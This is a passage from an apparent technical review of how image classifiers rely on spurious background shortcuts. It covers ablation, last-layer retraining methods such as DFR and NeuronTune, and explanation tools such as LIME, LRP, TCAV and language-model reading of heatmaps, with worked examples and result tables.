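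*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for biases in a dataset. It hides either the region where a direction is active or everything else, then uses CLIP to measure how well the image still matches the class name. Directions that matter little by this test count as context, and context that is unusually strong in a class counts as a bias. For each biased class in NICO++, a benchmark with known context biases, the tool retrieved ten images that should show the biasing context. It was right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

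In ImageNet and other datasets, it found an average of 2.45 biases per class, such as beaches for leatherback turtles. This number depends partly on the cut-off. Because the cut-off is relative to the other context in the class, some context will nearly always exceed it.

Finding these biases in CLIP's representations of the photographs doesn't show that any particular classifier uses them. To test classifiers, Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's test images by whether the object's own features and the biased context were strong or weak. All 34 networks tended to do best when both were strong and worst when both were weak. They did better with a clear object in unusual surroundings than with an unclear object in its usual surroundings, which suggests they relied more on the object overall.

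Most of this research uses transformers, but *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes. One direction responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing this direction reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because churches have other recognisable features. Suppressing it also slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws, so the network had apparently learned to use tower-like shapes as evidence against a chainsaw.

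In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of switching off single neurons and learned directions in CLIP that responded more strongly when a Waterbirds image had a particular background. Switching off neurons left worst-group accuracy at 22.4% in every layer. Switching off directions raised it to 24.6% in the best layer, or to 36.6% if accuracy on other groups was allowed to fall by up to 4%. The gain to 24.6% is weak evidence because it is the best result from 12 layers and several autoencoders.

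It is hard to find the few directions, among thousands, that a given classifier uses. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) took a public dictionary of 6,144 directions and a new classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The direction that was most active on photographs of these cars responded to trains in general, so it did not explain how the classifier distinguishes the two. So they used an image generator to edit images along one direction at a time. They then ranked the directions by how often the edit changed the classifier's prediction, counting only edits that had changed the intended feature.

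Graffiti again ranked near the top. Neuhaus and colleagues had found it in a CNN, and this classifier is built on a vision transformer, so the cause is probably ImageNet's photographs rather than a particular architecture. The ranking also revealed a new shortcut, which an automatic labeller had misleadingly named "tracks". The edited images showed that the classifier was responding to a view straight down a track as it recedes into the distance, not to rails in general.

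## Does the network rely on a background feature, and does suppressing it help?

Ablation tests whether a network relies on a unit by switching the unit off and running the same photographs through the network again. If a duck classifier relies on a unit that responds to water, switching that unit off should lower accuracy for ducks in water and hardly change it for ducks on land.

The usual way to switch off a unit is to set its activation to zero at every position. Another is to set it to the unit's mean over many images. Either way, the unit no longer carries any information about the photograph. For a penultimate-layer neuron $j$, the logit of class $k$ changes by

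$$-w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) \;\text{ (zero)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad -w_{kj}\big(\phi_j(x) - \bar\phi_j\big) \;\text{ (mean)}$$

where $\bar\phi_j$ is the neuron's mean activation. For a given class, the two results differ by the same amount in every image. In earlier layers the choice matters more. Zero is an ordinary value for a unit that is silent on most photographs, but if a unit normally fires at around 5, later layers have hardly ever received a zero from it.

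In the invented hummingbird network, the image of a bee on a feeder scores 2.5 for hummingbird and 1.5 for bee. Setting the feeder neuron to zero changes these scores to −0.5 and 1.2, so the network correctly classifies the image as a bee. It still recognises both hummingbirds.

### Measuring each kind of image separately

The earlier model of waterbirds and landbirds, which had one object cue and one background cue, shows why average accuracy is a poor measure here. Both cues average zero over the training set, so zero ablation and mean ablation give the same result:

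| Cue switched off | Background matches the bird | Background doesn't match | All training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 7% | 95% |
| Background | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Object | 99.9% | 0.1% | 95% |

The middle columns show that the model depends on the background, and that suppressing the background feature helps with birds in unusual places but hurts with the others. Judging by the last column alone, one would keep the background feature and remove the bird feature.

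### A ski resort without its snow units

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablated units in VGG-16, an older CNN that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time and without retraining, and ranked the units by how much accuracy on a given class fell. For "ski resort", the four highest-ranked units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

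The network's accuracy on ski resorts is how often it correctly distinguishes them from an equal number of other scenes, so guessing would get 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured these accuracies on other images, so the drop isn't just from picking units that happened to matter for the test photographs. Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing each class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

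This is strong evidence that the network relies on those units, but it doesn't mean snow is a shortcut, because snow is arguably part of a ski resort scene. Snow is a more suspect cue for "shovel", and Dreyer and colleagues found an ImageNet network that uses it for that class. One could test this by ablating the snow units and comparing how well the network classifies shovels in snow and shovels in a shed.

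### Units that back each other up

An ablation that doesn't change the prediction is harder to interpret, because other units may do the same job. Suppose the invented hummingbird network had three identical feeder neurons, each supplying a third of the feeder's contribution. Removing any one of them would leave the bee photograph with scores of 1.5 for hummingbird and 1.4 for bee, so the network would still misclassify it. Removing two would lower the scores to 0.5 and 1.3, and the network would correctly classify the photograph as a bee.

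Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Bau and colleagues found several concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", that more than one unit matched.

Even so, single units can matter a great deal to particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on scenes and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

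These results help explain the earlier finding that a unit's selectivity for a class is a poor guide to its importance. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less to overall accuracy, but found that they matter more to the class they affect most. A background unit could likewise seem to have little effect on overall accuracy and still determine the network's answers for one class.

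To deal with redundancy, Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would further reduce a class's accuracy the most. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

### Activations that no photograph produces

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. If a photograph shows a lake and the units for waves and reflections are firing, setting the water unit to zero creates a combination of activations that may never have occurred in training. The later layers may then fail because the combination is unusual, even if they didn't depend on the water unit's information. Replacing activations with their means instead of zero makes each value ordinary, but the combination can still be unusual.

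One check is to remove the same number of random units, which made almost no difference in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. This control is somewhat weak, because a random unit's activation is often near zero on a given photograph, so setting it to zero changes little. Removing units with activations similar to those of the units being tested would be a fairer comparison.

Bau and colleagues' results provide two better checks. Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the removal didn't disrupt the network in general. And removing 492 of 512 units must produce very unnatural activations, yet the network could still pick out ski resorts. (It could do little else, since its accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.)

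### Retraining only the last layer

If a network relies on water to recognise ducks, switching off its water units will help only if the network has also learned something about ducks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training a ResNet-50 on several versions of the Waterbirds dataset, then evaluating it on the usual images and on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

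| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network had never trained on images of waterbirds on land, and it did very badly on birds shown against the wrong background. But when the background was removed, it recognised the birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had evidently encoded the bird but then given the background too much weight.

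All three networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably already contained many bird features. The researchers therefore also trained small networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a car or truck. When the digit predicted the class in 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could use the network's features to tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on cars and trucks without digits. When the digit predicted the class in every training image, the classifier couldn't do this reliably, which suggests that a strong enough shortcut can stop a network from learning the object properly.

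Kirichenko and colleagues turned their finding into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Collect a smaller set of images with equal numbers from every group, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. These should preferably be images the network hasn't trained on.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer, and train a new last layer on the balanced images.

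For two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the new layer's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i\,(w^\top \phi(x_i) + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the layer's predictions are confident and correct. Water is now equally common behind both kinds of bird, so a neuron that responds only to water does little to reduce this term. The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, so training tends to set the weights on such neurons to zero.

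| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA hair colour, worst group | CelebA hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Group DRO (Sagawa et al.) trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it performs worst. It needs a group label for every training image, while DFR does about as well with group labels for only a small validation set. Average accuracy falls because it mostly reflects the common groups, which benefited from the shortcut.

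The gain comes more from the balanced images than from retraining itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) varied the group balance of the training and retraining sets while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant improvements only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. If every available photograph of a cow shows grass, a new last layer will learn to use grass again.

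### When one neuron encodes both

Reweighting works best if some neurons encode the object and others the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such neurons using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets to balance the groups.

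DFR gave 96% of the last layer's connections a weight of zero. Some of the neurons it dropped responded mainly to patches or the edge of the image, and some of those it kept responded only to the lesion. But it also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. Changing such a neuron's weight in the last layer can't separate its two responses.

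Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, while accuracy on harmless ones without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. After retraining, the network did better with a patch than without one in both classes, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for harmless ones, even though it was supposed to ignore patches. This may be because the added patches looked different from the real ones, which gave the network a new clue in the balanced images. Le and colleagues don't test this, and they warn that their findings may not apply to other datasets.

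The last layer may also receive too little information about the object. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They trained a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Methods that retrain the whole network, such as CoRM, could in principle also change the mixed neurons.

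### Finding suspects from the network's mistakes

DFR needs someone to know about the shortcut and label the groups. SpuFix doesn't need balanced images, but a person still has to pick out the spurious components. NeuronTune, the method of Zheng and colleagues, needs only the ordinary class labels, because it identifies neurons that are more active when the network is wrong.

For each neuron $i$ and class $y$, it computes

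$$\delta_i^y = \text{median activation on misclassified images} - \text{median activation on correct ones}$$

Both medians come from images of class $y$. If the difference is positive for any class, NeuronTune flags the neuron. It then sets all flagged neurons to zero and retrains the last layer without them, using equal numbers of images from each class.

Suppose a neuron responds to trees, and its activations on ten waterbird photographs are as follows:

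| Network's answer | Activations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Right | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 3.0 | 0.4 |

The score is $1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2$, so NeuronTune flags the neuron. The one correct image with an activation of 3.0 has little influence because the score uses medians.

A neuron that responds to water would get a negative score for waterbirds, as an object neuron would, because the network mostly gets waterbirds right when there is water. But the landbirds it gets wrong are the ones on water, so the same neuron would get a positive score for landbirds, and one positive score is enough to identify it as a background neuron.

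This rule is riskier with many classes. Zheng and colleagues argue that a biased neuron for one class can't be a core neuron for another if the task is well defined. ImageNet seems to be a counterexample, since Singla and colleagues' mountain neuron was spurious for ibex and core for volcano. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of zero, almost any neuron could also get a positive score for some class by chance.

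On the benchmarks, NeuronTune did well:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Class-balanced retraining, no neurons removed | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| NeuronTune, neurons chosen on training images | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| NeuronTune, neurons chosen on validation images | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| NeuronTune, also retrained on validation images | 92.5% | 87.3% |
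| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% |

The second row shows that removing the neurons accounts for much of the gain. The neurons also have to be removed completely. When the researchers multiplied the flagged activations by 0.2 instead of zero, CelebA's worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, no better than the 73.0% without suppression. The new last layer can undo this scaling by making those neurons' weights five times larger.

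Choosing neurons on the training images worked much worse, possibly because the network had already memorised them. A network that has memorised its few waterbirds on land classifies them all correctly, which hides its reliance on the background.

New images don't help if they share the shortcut. Barlow, the earlier method based on mistakes, would miss the water behind the drakes for the same reason. If every cow in the validation set stands on grass, the network may still miss a few small or half-hidden cows, but its grass neuron will be about as active in those photographs as in the ones it gets right. The neuron's score will then be near zero, and NeuronTune may flag neurons unrelated to grass.

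Half the birds of each kind in the Waterbirds validation set have the wrong background, so the method gets plenty of informative mistakes without any group labels. CelebA is a harder test because blond men, the group where the shortcut fails, make up only about 1% of the data.

### Five methods with very few images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods under much less favourable conditions. They used five datasets, each with a known shortcut:

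- **Squares:** tell bright squares from dark ones; the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** recognise a smile; the shortcut is how bold an added watermark is.
- **CelebA Blond:** recognise blond hair; the shortcut is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17:** find breast cancer in tissue samples; the shortcut is a colour tint that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones; the shortcut is their size.

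Every dataset except Follicles had two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had the shortcut value typical of that class. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed, and the other was split evenly between shortcut values. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so the rarest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. The networks were ResNet-18s with random starting weights.

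Besides DFR and Group DRO, the study tested three methods that build on explanations of the network's behaviour. P-ClArC resembles mean ablation, applied to a direction in a layer instead of a single unit. It finds the direction $v$ (of length 1) that separates images with the shortcut from images without it, then replaces each image's activations $a$ with

$$a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average over images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so later layers can't use it. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to changes along $v$.

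Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training images. An image generator changes each photograph just enough to flip the network's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, a network meant to detect smiles might rely on a watermark. If the generator made an unsmiling person smile, the method discards the image. If it only made the watermark bolder, the method adds the image to the training set with its original label, because the set lacked unsmiling people with bold watermarks.

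The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, with each group counting equally, for six of the nine versions:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
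| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD ranked first on six of the nine versions and second on two. It didn't help on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers couldn't determine why because judging the generated tissue images takes expert knowledge.

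CFKD's lead is probably real, but the comparison favours it. Bender is one of CFKD's developers. CFKD's teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, and none of the other methods had anything like it. DFR had to reuse training images, against its inventors' advice. On most datasets it had 32 images, and the network usually classified them perfectly already, so there was almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it finished close behind CFKD.

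### Labelling the groups and choosing a model

All the methods except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which pixels influenced the network's answer. It worked almost perfectly on Squares. On four of the nine versions, they couldn't get labels good enough to use. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the rare group of unsmiling people with bold watermarks, but only 20% of them belonged there. Sometimes it found a different pattern, such as the background colour in CelebA Blond. The automatic clustering step almost never gave usable groups, so they usually had to outline the clusters by hand.

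Even with perfect labels, it was hard to choose between settings of the same method. With two validation images in a rare group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5. The symmetric versions have two rare groups, so they have four such images. A model that guesses on them has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If someone tries 20 such models, and their guesses are independent, there's a 72% chance that at least one will get all four right.

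The results show signs of this kind of luck. RR-ClArC did better on symmetric Squares with SpRAy's slightly wrong labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%). On Follicles, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test set, while another that differed only in how it calculated the shortcut's direction would have reached 81.1%. DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings to tune, so luck is less likely to decide which of their models is selected.

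## Can explanation methods reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Methods such as DFR work only after someone has noticed the shortcut, and explanation methods are supposed to help people notice it. Many of them produce an attribution map, a heatmap that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. A person then judges whether the bright areas make sense.

### Snow behind the wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

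They then explained its answers with their own method, LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gives to "wolf" for each copy.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, and highlight the patches with large positive weights.

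The linear model $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches are visible. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. LIME also limits the number of patches that $g$ can use, so that a person can take in the result.

Suppose a photograph has only two patches, a wolf and some snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the full photograph, 0.8 with the wolf greyed out, 0.2 with the snow greyed out and 0.1 with both greyed out. The linear model $0.1 + 0.1 \times \text{wolf} + 0.7 \times \text{snow}$ fits all four probabilities exactly, so LIME highlights the snow because it has the larger weight.

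Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten photographs and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same photographs, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the classifier.

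That's a big change, but the test was fairly easy. The two mistakes already pointed to snow, which may be how 12 students guessed it unaided. There was also no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs a second time. And LIME could highlight the snow because it was there in the photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of visible or hidden patches can explain why.

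### A tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that, unlike the snow, nobody had planted. The paper compares a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that isn't a CNN. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes, and both recognised horses very well.

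Heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier's "horse" score fell sharply. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

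They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, a unit $i$ in the layer below receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$'s activation. In the invented hummingbird network, the bee on a feeder has a hummingbird logit of 2.5, made up of 3.0 from the feeder neuron and −0.5 from the stripes neuron. If the feeder neuron gets two-thirds of its activation from a unit for red plastic and one-third from a unit for flower shapes, it passes on relevances of 2.0 and 1.0. At the pixels, the relevances still add up to 2.5. Because every unit along the way gets a relevance too, LRP can help to find the units that carry a shortcut as well as the pixels that trigger it.

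A person still has to look at the heatmaps, and a large dataset produces thousands, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It shrinks the heatmaps to a uniform size, then groups similar ones with spectral clustering, a method that links similar items and looks for sets with few links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects. SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images into four groups, which highlighted a horse and rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

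SpRAy's more impressive find was in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed a group of aeroplane heatmaps that were bright in the padding, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

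Explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. The padding was always at the edges, which made the heatmaps resemble one another and probably helped SpRAy find it. But in Delzer and Bender's later tests on very small datasets, SpRAy's groups of heatmaps were often unusable.

### Planting shortcuts to see who finds them

Reported successes don't show how often these methods fail, because researchers can't report a shortcut they missed. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore trained networks with known shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

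They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. For a signal tied to class $k$, they measured

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x^{+}) = k \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq k\big)$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's answer for an image without the signal and $\hat{y}(x^{+})$ is its answer once they add it. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

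For heatmaps, they tested four methods that use the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. They measured how similar two heatmaps were with the structural similarity index. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover all four methods and all three tasks:

| What they compared | Tag | Blur |
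|---|---|---|
| **Known signal:** a spurious network's heatmap and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| **Unknown signal:** heatmaps from spurious and normal networks, for images without the signal | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| **False alarms:** heatmaps from spurious and normal networks, for images with the signal | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

Higher numbers are better in the first row and worse in the other two. The first row shows that the heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but hardly ever highlighted the blur.

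The false alarms are more worrying. On dog photographs with a tag, the simplest gradient method's heatmaps for spurious networks had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal heatmap in which only the tag matters. The similarity was 0.76 for normal networks, which ignored the tag, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which kind of network they had. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that the gradients of ordinary networks can highlight places that don't affect the answer.

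The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between heatmaps from spurious and normal networks was only 0.32 to 0.42, so they did look different. Two normal networks might differ just as much, though, and someone checking a network usually has no normal version to compare it with. The conclusion is plausible, but it needs better evidence than these numbers.

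### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce heatmaps. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures whether a class score depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test for a hospital tag, one collects images with tags and images without, and trains a linear classifier to separate them by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights form the concept activation vector $v_C$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the tag on image $x$ is

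$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla_h f_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's activations and $f_k$ is the class's logit. A positive value means that a small step along $v_C$, towards "more tag", raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is positive. Because a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of images somehow, the researchers trained each one 100 times and tested whether the result was significant.

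TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. But when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the scores of normal and spurious networks, so TCAV can reveal the tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

ACE, a related method, avoids this by cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. In the researchers' tests, its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

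Influence functions, the other kind of explanation, estimate how much each training image affected the network's loss on a test image. The top-ranked training images tended to have tags when the test image had one, but otherwise they gave little sign of the shortcut. One common check, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class, even made the spurious networks look better. This share rose when the network relied on the signal, because all the images with the signal were in one class.

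### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and gave the others no hint. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

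| Explanation | Normal network, no hint | Spurious network, no hint | Normal network, hint | Spurious network, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, no method led people to reject the spurious networks. With a hint, only TCAV did, and only for the visible signals.

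The paper's conclusion that none of the methods was effective without a hint is a little harsh. Among people without a hint, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of spurious networks from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. With influence functions this looks like general distrust, because normal networks also got a 3. But people with heatmaps or TCAV still gave normal networks a 4, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the spurious ones. Still, a 3 is a neutral rating, and in a hospital it might not stop anyone from using the network.

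Ribeiro and colleagues' students did much better because they knew about spurious correlations from their courses, the photographs included two revealing mistakes, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart, which was almost a hint.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replaced the human with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a network with a shortcut. The EDS is this classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it did no better than guessing.

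The networks had to recognise simple computer-generated shapes, and the shortcut was a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each shortcut, 100 networks were trained that relied on it and 100 that didn't. Explanations from 70 networks in each group were used to train the second classifier, and explanations from the other 30 in each group were used to test it.

| Explanation | Flat shapes (square, stripe, noise) | 3D shapes (square, stripe, noise) |
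|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80%, 83%, 72% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Influential training images | 89%, 88%, 80% | 68%, 87%, 70% |
| Extracted concepts | 72%, 71%, 74% | 60%, 72%, 57% |

On the 3D shapes, the shortcut was detectable from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even for images that didn't contain it and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that a person would see nothing odd in those heatmaps.

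They also found a flaw in the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They built perfect heatmaps, which always highlight whatever the network relies on, and compared them with pure noise. On the unknown-signal measure, the perfect heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996, although only the heatmaps contained any information. The EDS was 82% for the perfect heatmaps and 51% for the noise.

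The two studies have opposing titles but don't really conflict. One found that people mostly failed to spot the shortcut, and the other found that the explanations contain traces of it that software can learn to read. But the software had the big advantage of learning from 70 networks that all relied on the shortcut it had to detect, and nobody can assemble such a collection for a shortcut they don't know about. The published scores therefore show that the information exists, but not that software can use it to find an unsuspected shortcut. A fairer test would train the software on networks that rely on a square and test it on networks that rely on a stripe. If that worked, one could build a general shortcut detector.

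### Asking a language model to read the heatmaps

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, used GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, to read heatmaps. They first selected the training images on which the network was most confident, since shortcuts tend to make decisions easy. In their test on knee X-rays, 56% of the selected images contained the shortcut, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.

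For each image, the researchers treat the positive part of the heatmap as a distribution over pixels and fit several overlapping blobs to it, so that each blob covers one concentration of evidence. GPT-4o receives the image, the blobs and a short description of the class written by a person. It describes what each blob covers and says whether that is relevant to the class, and a second prompt turns this into a yes or no. The researchers then retrain the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the irrelevant areas.

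The shortcut in the knee X-rays was an "L" or "R" tag, which they had added to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. They counted how often a blob that the language model flagged did contain part of a tag:

| Language model | Flagged blobs that contained a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 |

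The first column doesn't count tags that the model missed, so GPT-5 may have missed some despite scoring 100%. But the gains in worst-group accuracy suggest the better models' verdicts were more useful. In a separate study, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant blobs 88% of the time.

This comes close to finding an unsuspected shortcut automatically, because the person describes the class and not the shortcut. On photographs of skin lesions, where the planted shortcut was a coloured bandage, GPT-4o flagged every blob that wasn't on the lesion. That also catches shadows and reflections that nobody thought of, but it's essentially a location check and, like other location checks, misses shortcuts on the object itself. A better language model can't help if the heatmap is wrong, and Adebayo and colleagues' false alarms suggest that it often is.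 GPT-5 already interprets the blobs so well that the heatmaps may now be the weaker part.

### Looking at the training images instead

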